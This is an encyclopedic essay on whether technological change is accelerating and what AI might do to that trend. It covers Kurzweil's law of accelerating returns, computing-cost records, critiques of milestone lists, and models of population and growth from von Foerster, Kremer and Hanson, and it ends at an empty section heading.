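# Artificial intelligence and the accelerating pace of technological change

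## What accelerating change means and how AI enters the argument

Accelerating change is the claim that the rate of technological change rises over time. Writers have made this claim about the last few decades, the centuries since the Industrial Revolution and the whole history of life on Earth. Artificial intelligence has a special place in the argument because it can take over part of the work of inventing, while most technologies change how people farm, travel or talk to each other. If AI systems do that work well enough, progress in AI could change the speed of progress in other fields and in AI research itself.

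People who disagree about this often disagree, without noticing, about what "faster" means.

### Three curves

A measure of technology that stands at 1 today and will stand at 2 in twenty years could follow at least three simple rules. Under linear growth, it gains the same amount every year. Under exponential growth, it grows by the same percentage every year, so it keeps doubling every twenty years. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as the measure grows, so the doubling time shrinks. In the example below, each doubling takes half as long as the one before: twenty years, then ten, then five. The figures in brackets are the yearly growth rates at each point.

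| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (5%) | 1 (3.5%) | 1 (2.5%) |
| 10 | 1.5 (3.3%) | 1.41 (3.5%) | 1.33 (3.3%) |
| 20 | 2 (2.5%) | 2 (3.5%) | 2 (5%) |
| 30 | 2.5 (2%) | 2.83 (3.5%) | 4 (10%) |
| 35 | 2.75 (1.8%) | 3.36 (3.5%) | 8 (20%) |
| 40 | 3 (1.7%) | 4 (3.5%) | infinite |
| 60 | 4 (1.3%) | 8 (3.5%) | no value |
| 80 | 5 (1%) | 16 (3.5%) | no value |

In the exponential column, the measure gains 1 over the first twenty years, then 2, 4 and 8 over the next three twenty-year periods. Someone living through this would reasonably say that each generation sees twice as much change as the last, but a statistician would calculate a growth rate of 3.5% a year for every period and report that nothing had sped up.

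In the hyperbolic column, the growth rate is proportional to the level. If *x* is the level, d*x*/d*t* = *x*²/40, compared with d*x*/d*t* = 0.035*x* for the exponential. The solution is *x* = 40/(40 − *t*), which grows without limit as *t* approaches 40 years. The doubling times of 20, 10, 5, 2.5 and so on also add up to 40 years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic trend has to break before that date, and the formula doesn't show what replaces it. Such curves come into the debate mainly because some researchers have fitted them to estimates of world population over thousands of years.

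In the row for year 10, the three values are 1.5, 1.41 and 1.33, which are too close to distinguish using a measure with an error of about ten percent. Short or noisy data series are therefore seldom enough to show which curve a technology is on.

### Two meanings of "acceleration"

Writers use "acceleration" both for the growing steps of an exponential and for a growth rate that itself rises. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who did much to popularise the subject, uses it both ways. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) explains acceleration as repeated multiplication by a constant, the plain exponential in the middle column. But Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, had already made a stronger claim, based largely on the falling cost of computing, that the rate of exponential growth also grows exponentially. Under this "double" exponential, doubling times shrink,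 but the quantity stays finite at every date, whereas a hyperbolic curve becomes infinite at a finite date.

Accelerating progress is supposed to lead to a point usually called the "singularity". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay critical of Kurzweil, traces the name to the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity. In this case, the function is the rate of progress. A hyperbola has such a point, unlike either of Kurzweil's curves. Kurzweil concedes that growth rates remain finite and writes that a nearly vertical curve would look like a rupture to people with today's minds.

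Kurzweil estimates that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years' worth of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. Ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time, is enough to produce this figure. He assumes that the yearly rate of progress doubles every decade, so the first decade brings 20 years' worth, the second 40, the third 80 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. The same calculation run backward gives about 20 years' worth for the whole twentieth century, which is the figure in his 2005 book. The thousandfold gap between the two centuries comes from ten doublings, and anything that grew by about 7% a year for a hundred years would increase by about as much. The estimate still requires a unit for measuring progress and a reason to think that the rate doubles every decade.

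There is no unit for technology as a whole, so researchers use stand-ins, and four terms come up often. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, that researchers use to score and compare AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Total factor productivity is the part of economic output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain. If a bakery with the same staff and ovens makes 2% more bread than last year, its total factor productivity has risen by 2%.

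Benchmark scores, training compute and total factor productivity can each mislead about the speed of technological change. A benchmark scored in percent has a ceiling of 100, so gains on it must flatten however fast the models improve. Training compute measures what goes into a model and is a weak guide to how useful the model is. Total factor productivity is a residual, so it includes the effects of better management and data errors as well as new technology. The choice of scale also affects whether progress looks fast. If models gain ten points on a test every time training compute grows tenfold, and compute grows exponentially, the score rises in a straight line over time. One person could correctly call this progress explosive based on the compute, while another could correctly call it steady based on the score.

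### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary of the mathematician and computer pioneer John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) mentioned a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The wording is Ulam's, and he gave the subject only one sentence. Von Neumann himself wrote about acceleration in a 1955 article, excerpted in the online post *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*. He expected progress to speed up further and worried that its effects already spanned the Earth, so people could no longer absorb them by spreading out, but neither he nor Ulam mentioned thinking machines in these passages.

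In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

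Nearly thirty years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) combined Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine with von Neumann's term "singularity". Vinge read von Neumann as still thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He compared the expected jump in speed to the difference between animals and humans. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran the same experiments at much higher speed would open a comparable gap over humans. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

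Kurzweil turned the idea into a general theory of history, first in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and then in the 2001 essay. He argued that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up because each stage supplies the tools for the next, and he called this the law of accelerating returns. In this view, machine intelligence continues a very old process, whereas Good and Vinge had seen it as a break from the past.

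These ideas share a vocabulary but are not entirely consistent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, sorted them into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007): accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. A reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, associates them with Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively. In its strong form, the accelerating-change school holds that technology follows smooth curves that forecasters can extend. Vinge described a point at which existing models "must be discarded", which is hard to reconcile with smooth, predictable curves over the same years.

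### What AI might do to the trend

For this dispute, it is more useful to group views by the effect they attribute to AI on the rate of change. There are three main views.

AI may be one more technology that continues the existing trend. Steam, electricity and the computer each changed much of life, and the rich economies that adopted them kept growing by a few percent a year. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", are prominent proponents of this view. If they are right, the benefits should arrive over decades, as firms and professions reorganise their work, and total factor productivity should keep growing at rates seen over the last century. A decade or more of productivity growth well above the historical range would count against their view. Fast gains on benchmarks would not, since the view is largely about what happens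 after a model is released.

A second possibility is that AI sustains a trend that would otherwise be faltering by now. In Kurzweil's account, a particular approach, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, gives exponential growth until engineers exhaust it, and then another approach takes over. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and computing power to keep growing. He also expects the rate of growth to rise, which this mechanism does not require. In Vinge's scenario where no replacement appears, hardware improvement levels off because people cannot automate the increasingly complex work of design, and the world enjoys a golden age that is also "an end of progress".

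On this view, the overall pace of progress would stay steady while its sources changed. Older methods would yield less per researcher or per dollar, and fields that use AI heavily would keep up their pace better than fields that do not. But the overall pace would look the same if AI were an ordinary technology. Productivity growth of 1% a year in this decade and the next is compatible with both explanations. Telling them apart requires an estimate of how fast technology would have advanced without AI, which no statistical office produces. Comparing fields helps somewhat, but the fields that adopt AI first may well be those that were already advancing fastest.

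Good and Vinge give the third answer, that AI lifts the rate of change to a new level. Vinge wrote that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, "that progress will be much more rapid". The process behind this is now usually called recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. In Good's version, the machines do the designing by themselves. In milder versions, people stay in charge of the research and it is still expected to speed up, so anyone using the term needs to state how much of the work is left to humans.

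Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides the process into three feedback loops that could, in principle, be observed separately. AI can improve AI software, chip technology, and chip production. The software loop will probably be automated first, and it has the shortest delays because each cycle takes only as long as training a new model. The production loop will probably come last, since each cycle requires building new factories. A software loop too weak to produce an intelligence explosion alone might still produce one in combination with better chips.

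If AI is lifting the rate of change, doubling times should shrink first in AI research, and measures of software progress should show this well before national accounts do. Flat productivity statistics in the early years are therefore evidence against a large effect on the economy so far, but only weak evidence about whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. Some of the signs Vinge listed are weaker tests than they seem. He expected automation to reach higher and higher-level jobs and new ideas to spread ever faster, but both could also result from a technology that is important but ordinary.

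A temporary rise in growth can also be mistaken for a lasting one. Suppose an economy that normally grows by 2% a year adopts AI over ten years and ends up 20% richer than it would otherwise have been. It grows by about 3.9% a year during that decade, then returns to 2% once adoption is complete. The level of output is permanently higher, but the long-run growth rate has not changed. A decisive step, meaning a lasting rise in the rate of technological or economic change beyond anything seen in the last century, would mean that growth stayed high after adoption ended. While adoption is still under way, it is impossible to tell from growth figures alone whether the increase will last.

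## Milestone lists and the falling cost of computing

Anyone who thinks AI will continue a long acceleration first has to show that the acceleration took place. Much of the evidence comes from Kurzweil's books and essays, which list turning points in the history of life and technology and track how much computation a dollar has bought since about 1900. The computing records hold up fairly well, although Kurzweil draws stronger conclusions from them than they support. The lists are much weaker evidence, and more accurate dates would not fix the problem.

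### How the law works

The feedback behind the law of accelerating returns is easiest to see in computers, Kurzweil's example in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004). Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. Later engineers used computers that filled in many details of the next generation's design. Spending creates a second feedback loop, because people spend more on computing as it gets cheaper, and some of that money goes into improving it.

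In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil turns both loops into a small model. Let *W* be the stock of knowledge about building computers and *V* the computing power that a dollar buys. He assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to *V*. Then *W* grows in proportion to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth. Next he adds *N*, the amount spent on computing, which grows exponentially on its own. The equation becomes d*W*/d*t* = *kNW*, so the percentage growth rate of knowledge is *kN* and climbs as spending climbs. The solution is a double exponential. (The formula he prints for this case is slightly different, since its logarithm grows with the square of time, but the curve he fits to the data is a true double exponential.)

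The model's main assumption is that a given amount of spending always produces the same percentage improvement, however advanced the technology already is. The research on chip-making discussed below provides direct evidence on whether this is true.

The law also depends on new designs replacing exhausted ones. Kurzweil counts five kinds of computing hardware since the US census of 1890: mechanical and electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, applies only to integrated circuits. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 machines on a logarithmic scale. Steady exponential growth would give a straight line, but his curved upward. He estimated that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until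 1966, and every year by 2001.

### Independent records of computing costs

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus assembled a larger data set, comparing the price and performance of 253 devices, with hand calculation as the starting point. He defined one unit of computing power as that of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. He rated early machines mainly by how fast they added, and modern ones by how fast they ran standard test programs. On this measure, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006.

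Almost all of that fall came after the Second World War. Nordhaus estimated a separate rate of decline for each decade after 1945. The halving times below follow from his continuous rates.

| Period | Yearly fall in cost per calculation | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over 100 years |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years |
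| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years |

The rate before 1945 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Nordhaus warns of large errors in the early data. Machines were not yet far ahead of people. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, an abacus champion from the Japanese postal ministry beat the US Army's best local operator of an electric calculator in four of five events. Kurzweil's figure of a doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 may average a long period of little progress with the first few years of rapid progress. After 1945, the table shows progress slowing for three decades and then jumping, rather than doubling times shrinking smoothly. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown.

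Nagy, Farmer and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute (2011) examined the same question statistically in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They studied six series covering data storage, data transmission and calculation, five of which reach back to the nineteenth century. They kept only record-breaking performances and fitted a family of curves that includes the plain exponential as a special case. For all six series, they rejected the plain exponential in favour of faster growth with shrinking doubling times.

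The form of the faster growth remained unclear. Nagy and colleagues also tried Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of plain exponentials joined at a breakpoint. On a score that penalises extra parameters, the joined pair did better than the hyperbolic curve in five of the six series, and the double exponential did worse than the hyperbolic curve in four, but the margins were too small to establish which curve was best. Forecasts depend heavily on this choice. If growth in computing sped up once, in the 1940s, and then continued at a roughly steady rate, its history gives no reason to expect another jump. A double exponential or a hyperbola would mean that growth keeps accelerating, but the estimated dates at which the hyperbolas become infinite were too uncertain to use.

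Part of the dispute over these curves is about what "exponential" means. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014) recounts an exchange between Kurzweil and Ilkka Tuomi, who had criticised claims of exponential trends in computing. Kurzweil answered as if Tuomi had called the trend linear. He compared a computer he used in 1967, which cost several million dollars, with a recent $2,000 machine that was 4,000 times as fast. But Tuomi was using "exponential" in the strict sense. Kurzweil's comparison shows huge progress, but it doesn't establish an exponential trend, because almost any type of rising curve can fit two points.

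Nordhaus's series ends in 2006, and Nagy and colleagues used data published that year, so neither study covers the chips that run today's AI systems. Kurzweil's fitted formula, extended to the present, implies that computing per dollar doubled about every 14 months in 2000 and doubles every ten or eleven months in 2026. If the doubling time had stayed what it was in 2000, a dollar in 2026 would buy about one fourteenth as much computing as the formula gives. Growth in the computing used to train AI models can't show whether the doubling time has shortened, because it also reflects bigger budgets.

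### From a cost curve to 2029 and 2045

To link cheaper computing to human-level AI, Kurzweil estimates the computing power of a brain. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 buys that much computing power around 2023 and the equivalent of ten billion brains around 2049. He is not very worried about uncertainty in the brain estimate, and on his assumptions he is right, because the curve is so steep around 2023 that a tenfold error moves the date by only about three years.

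From 2000 onward, however, Kurzweil switches to counting the kind of calculation used in neural networks, which he takes to be at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary computer operations. He estimates that this difference amounts to about six years. Whether $1,000 bought a brain's worth of computing in 2023 therefore depends heavily on what counts as a calculation.

He also concedes that hardware alone is not enough. He preferred to develop the software by copying the brain's design, using scanning robots the size of blood cells that he expected to be practical by 2030. He also mentioned training large neural networks and having them learn by reading, which is much closer to what AI companies have done. *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that Kurzweil has repeatedly claimed that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can do. The years between cheap enough hardware and 2029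 allow time to develop the software, but the cost curve doesn't determine how long that should take.

The date of 2045 comes from a later point on the same curve. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil expects $1,000 to buy about 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, roughly the capacity he assigns to all human brains together. If the world then spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, it will buy a billion of these thousand-dollar units each year, with a billion times the capacity of the whole human population. Treating this calculation as a forecast about intelligence requires assuming that the machines can use the extra calculations as well as brains use theirs.

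Kurzweil's earlier dated forecasts have a mixed record. The forecasts for 2009 in *Accelerating Intelligence* include fast wireless connections everywhere, computers that have "disappeared", and eyeglasses and contact lenses that write images directly onto the retina. Wireless internet spread quickly, but people in 2009 looked at screens, and most still do. He expected transistors to reach their size limit in 2019, but chipmakers kept shrinking them after that. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* argues that if "disappearing" only means that computers became smaller and more popular, the forecast came true but was hardly worth making. The article finds so many loopholes in his predictions that most are close to unfalsifiable, which also makes any overall success rate hard to trust. The forecast for 2029 is easier to test, because a machine that could do everything a person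 can do would be hard to overlook.

### Lists of turning points

Kurzweil's other main piece of evidence is a chart of major events from the origin of life to the computer. It plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. With both axes logarithmic, the points fall close to a straight line that slopes down toward the present. The intervals between events keep shrinking, which can look like a process heading for a climax.

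The physicist Theodore Modis collected data that Kurzweil used, and became one of his sharpest critics. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) explains how he grouped 302 events from fifteen timelines into 28 milestones. He acknowledges that only twelve of the timelines were independent. One had no dates, so he supplied them, another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. These problems might add noise to the trend in the data, but they would not produce it.

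Comparing each wait with the age of the event before it reveals a more serious problem. The table makes this comparison for seven of the 28 milestones, with 2000 as the present.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Wait for the next milestone | Wait as share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life on Earth | 4.0 billion | 1.9 billion | 48% |
| Cambrian explosion | 430 million | 220 million | 51% |
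| Chimpanzees and humans diverge | 5.1 million | 2.9 million | 57% |
| "Modern humans" emerge | 106,000 | 70,200 | 66% |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Renaissance | 539 | 316 | 59% |
| Modern physics, electricity | 100 | 50 | 50% |

In the full set, every gap between consecutive milestones except the last covers 35% to 75% of the time from the earlier milestone to 2000. Each milestone is therefore very roughly half as far before 2000 as the previous one.

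A list with that spacing produces a straight line on Kurzweil's chart whatever happened in history. If the wait is always about half the age, the logarithm of the wait equals the logarithm of the age minus a constant, which is the equation of a straight line. A wait can never be longer than the age, so no point can lie far above the line. Points far below it would require many ancient events close together, but most people who draw up lists name several events from the last century, a few from the last millennium and perhaps one from a stretch of ten million years. The line also converges on whatever date the author calls the present. Someone in 1900 who chose events with the same spacing would have found change accelerating toward 1900.

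Modis raises the same doubt at the end of his chapter. An acquaintance had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether anyone would think so in a thousand years. He writes that fading memory of distant events would be enough by itself to explain the exponential pattern.

Forgetting older events can't explain all of the apparent acceleration in milestone lists. Life existed for billions of years before animals did, and people went from steam engines to spaceflight in about two centuries. The rough claim that human culture changes far faster than species evolve therefore still holds. But the lists can't show whether technology has been speeding up over the last two hundred years, or how fast.

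By contrast, Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, found that the rate of innovation peaked in 1873 and had been falling since. He estimated that technology had reached 85% of an economic limit and would reach 95% in 2038. According to Reason (2005), he used a "subjective" list of 7,200 innovations since the Dark Ages, along with US patents per head. Patents per head peaked in 1915, had halved by 1985 and recovered to 75% of the peak by 1999.

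A fall in innovations per person doesn't show whether technological change slowed. The world had more than four times as many people in 2005 as in 1873, so the number of important inventions each year could have doubled or tripled while the rate per person fell. Patent counts also depend on patent law and companies' patenting habits. The list of innovations depends as much on its compilers as Modis's does, and a book of fixed length can easily underrepresent recent decades. *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026) used language models to build a data set of innovations from Wikipedia articles. This makes a list much bigger and easier to check, but Wikipedia's editors still decided what deserved an article.

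### Does growth always level off?

Modis's main argument against the singularity is that natural growth never stays exponential and instead follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens near a ceiling. The simplest version is *X*(*t*) = *M*/(1 + e^(−*α*(*t* − *t*₀))), where *M* is the ceiling, *t*₀ the midpoint and *α* the steepness. Early on, this is almost the same as an exponential. When the S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15% higher, but at the halfway point it is twice as high. In one of his examples, US oil production, an exponential fits the cumulative total from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve does, but the two curves diverge after that.

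Modis's rule of thumb, derived from such cases, is that a growing technology has already reached about 7% to 13% of its ceiling by the time it seriously affects society, so at most a fourteenfold increase remains. That limit would easily rule out Kurzweil's prediction for 2045, but the rule would have failed for computers. They were already running payrolls and guiding spacecraft by the 1970s, yet in Nordhaus's data the typical machine of 2000–2006 was about 11,000 times as powerful as the typical machine of the 1970s.

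Kurzweil accepts that each design follows an S-curve but argues that successive curves add up to an exponential. Modis replies that a chain of S-curves can form a larger S-curve, and cites the Italian railways, which spread in three waves and then stopped. Both patterns are possible, so the dispute is about how far away the outer ceiling is. Kurzweil puts the ultimate limits of matter and energy beyond this century. Modis estimates ceilings by fitting curves to past data, and his results depend heavily on the period he chooses. His curve for world population is already flattening if the data start in 1900, but has a ceiling of 1,750 billion people if they start at the time of Christ. He also expected internet use to stop growing at 72% of Americans and, within ten years, at 33% of people outside the United States and the European Union, but both figures turned out far too low.

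Evidence from many technologies supports Kurzweil's claim that successive S-curves combine into long-term exponential growth. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reviews earlier studies and concludes that performance in a whole field, as opposed to one product generation, improves exponentially over the long term. Short stretches can look like S-curves, but the flattening does not last. However, the review also finds that yearly rates of improvement are constant, which goes against his claim that the rates themselves rise.

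Modis also fitted an exponential and an S-curve to his 28 milestones. The exponential put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with infinite change by about 2023. The S-curve put the next two in 2033 and 2078. His later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, reports that none of the exponential's milestones appeared. He suggests that the S-curve's milestone, due around 2033, could be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. The test is weak because Modis decides what counts as a milestone, and someone else might have counted the smartphone or deep learning. He had also put the uncertainty in the singularity date at more than twenty years.

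His exponential fit gives an infinite result by 2023, and critics sometimes attribute something similar to Kurzweil. Kurzweil said that the world would repeat all the progress of the twentieth century in 14 years and then again in seven. Bess argues in *Appendix L* that continuing "and so on" soon becomes absurd. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to only 28 years. But under Kurzweil's rule that the rate of progress doubles every decade, the intervals run 14, 7, 4.7 and 3.5 years. These keep shrinking, but their sum grows without limit, so they don't lead to a final date.

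### More researchers for the same progress

A trend can stay steady because the work stays equally easy, or because more people keep joining it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) separates the two by treating growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. For Moore's law, it found that doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that research productivity for semiconductors falls by about 6.8% a year. At that rate, productivity halves roughly every ten years, so the industry has to double its research staff every decade to keep chips improving at the same pace.

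Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in other industries, products and firms. The blog Nintil points out that the study's method takes the existing rate of progress as given and calculates how much research effort it required. A later study that applied the method outside the United States also found that ideas were getting harder to find.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to measuring a researcher's output as a percentage improvement, as Bloom and colleagues do. An earlier draft of their paper put the increase in researchers at 25 times. By the time of that draft, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in 1970, so doubling their density again meant adding about 32 million times as much density as the first doubling had. Measured by density added, each researcher was achieving over a million times as much as before. Progress need not be exponential, so needing more researchers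 to keep it exponential is not obviously a sign of decline.

Percentage growth is the right measure for judging Kurzweil's law, because in his model the percentage growth rate of knowledge rises in proportion to the resources devoted to it. If the number of researchers is a fair proxy for those resources, an 18-fold increase in researchers should have made chip density grow about 18 times as fast. Instead, density kept doubling about every two years. Better tools surely helped the engineers, as Kurzweil says, but the problems became harder at least as quickly. The steady exponential growth in chip density has depended on exponential growth in the number of researchers, which the human population cannot sustain indefinitely. AI systems able to do research could enlarge the workforce much faster than training more engineers would, although they would face the same diminishing returns.

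## Ten thousand years of population and output

The researchers who kept Moore's law going came from a world population that had grown at a rising rate for most of history. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, extrapolated that growth in *Science* and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. As of early October 2026, the world has about 8.3 billion people.

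The exact date was probably a joke, but the curve it came from fitted the data well. Later researchers have explained why growth might rise with population, and some of them think the same process could start again with AI systems in place of people.

### The doomsday curve

Von Foerster's group collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They fitted this formula, in which *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year:

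*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The curve's typical error was about 7%, and the estimated final date was uncertain by five and a half years either way. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the curve is almost a simple hyperbola, with a growth rate roughly proportional to the population. The group reasoned that animals in a crowded habitat mostly compete, so their population growth slows as numbers rise, but that people can communicate and cooperate, so larger numbers might make them better at surviving.

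For more than thirty years after the article appeared, the population was larger than the formula predicted. The table compares the predicted and actual figures. The actual figures up to 1990 come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993), and the 1998 figure comes from a paper by the economist Brad De Long on the Equitable Growth site.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
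|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 1998 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| 2026 (January) | 205 | 8.3 |

In 1987, Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, about halfway between the original article and the doomsday date. Population fell below the curve a few years later.

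The growth rate had diverged from the curve much earlier. Population grew by 2.0% a year in the 1960s, when the formula predicted 1.6%. It grew by just under 1.9% a year in the 1970s, slightly less than the formula predicted, and by 1.8% in the 1980s, when the formula predicted 2.4%. The faster growth in the 1960s hid the later shortfall for about two decades. According to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the recent work on this question, the growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved.

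### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer derived the hyperbola from two assumptions, one about ideas and one about food.

An idea costs the same to invent however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something useful, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Kremer writes *A* for the level of technology, *p* for population and *g* for the research productivity of one person:

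(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *gp*

The assumption about food comes from Thomas Malthus. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Output is *Ap*^*α*, with *α* below 1, and income per person is *Ap*^(*α* − 1). Whenever income rises above a subsistence level *ȳ*, more children survive, until the larger population has pushed income back down. Technology therefore determines how many people can live:

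*p* = (*A*/*ȳ*)^(1/(1 − *α*))

Taking logarithms and differentiating shows that population grows 1/(1 − *α*) times as fast as technology. If landowners receive a third of output, then 1 − *α* is one third, and technology that is 1% better feeds about 3% more people. Substituting the equation for ideas gives

(d*p*/d*t*)/*p* = *gp*/(1 − *α*)

The growth rate is proportional to the population, as in von Foerster's formula. If the population starts at *p*₀, it is *p*(*t*) = 1/(1/*p*₀ − *gt*/(1 − *α*)) at time *t*, which becomes infinite when *t* reaches (1 − *α*)/(*gp*₀).

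The result holds even if ideas get harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues found they do for computer chips. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, and land's share is one third, population growth is proportional to *p*^(2/3) rather than to *p*, and population still reaches infinity at a finite date. Better technology supports more people, and in this model the additional inventors more than make up for the greater difficulty of finding ideas.

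Kremer compared population growth with population size in 37 periods since one million BC. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year. He also looked at regions that had developed in isolation. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If population drives technology, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology when Europeans reconnected them.

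| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.001 | 0 |

The five regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The population of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. Kremer calculates that chance alone would produce this order once in 120 times.

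Comparing places that could not copy each other gives better evidence than fitting another curve to world population. But there are only five such places here, and they differed in climate, crops and animals as well as size. The simple model also badly underestimates population density in the Americas. When Kremer set it to match the Old World's density, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, about a sixth of his estimate.

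Kremer did not expect population to become infinite. In a fuller version of his model, people take time to multiply, so technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, and income per person rises. Above some level of income, parents have fewer children and population growth falls. Hyperbolic population growth ends in the model because people become richer, without any famine or shortage of land.

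### A few jumps instead of one curve

A series of sudden accelerations can look like a smooth hyperbola if the data points are far enough apart. The economist Robin Hanson built his model on this possibility. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) describes two million years of world output as three periods of ordinary exponential growth, with transitions that can be abrupt or gradual.

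| Mode | Doubling time of output | Date it becomes dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

Hanson's model had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. His model has several more adjustable parameters than a hyperbola, so it should fit more closely.

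Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Hanson also counted the growth of animal brains before humans as an earlier mode, and hunting grew about 150 times as fast as that. If the next speedup is of similar size, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks in the new mode. His estimates of when it would start depend on the method. If output grows by about as much in each mode, the date is 1976 or 1996, both already past when he revised the paper. Another way of counting gives 2067 or 2075. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he predicts that within a century or so the economy will change to doubling every month or faster.

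The forecast of a doubling every two weeks depends on the form of the model. Hanson also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials, which matched the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8%. In that version, industry doubles output every 15 years, and the next doubling time could be anywhere from under three weeks to four years.

Another difficulty with the preferred version is that its doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of about 12% a year, which the world economy has never approached. Hanson explained the gap by saying that in 2000 the world was still in the middle of a slow transition, with output doubling about every 15 years and growth due to speed up. Output instead took 19 years to double again, from 2000 to 2019.

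Steady growth since 1970 is evidence against a hyperbola, which has to keep accelerating. It is much weaker evidence against Hanson's sequence of growth modes, because growth is steady within each mode. That also makes his general idea hard to test before the next jump.

### Random growth and the year 2047

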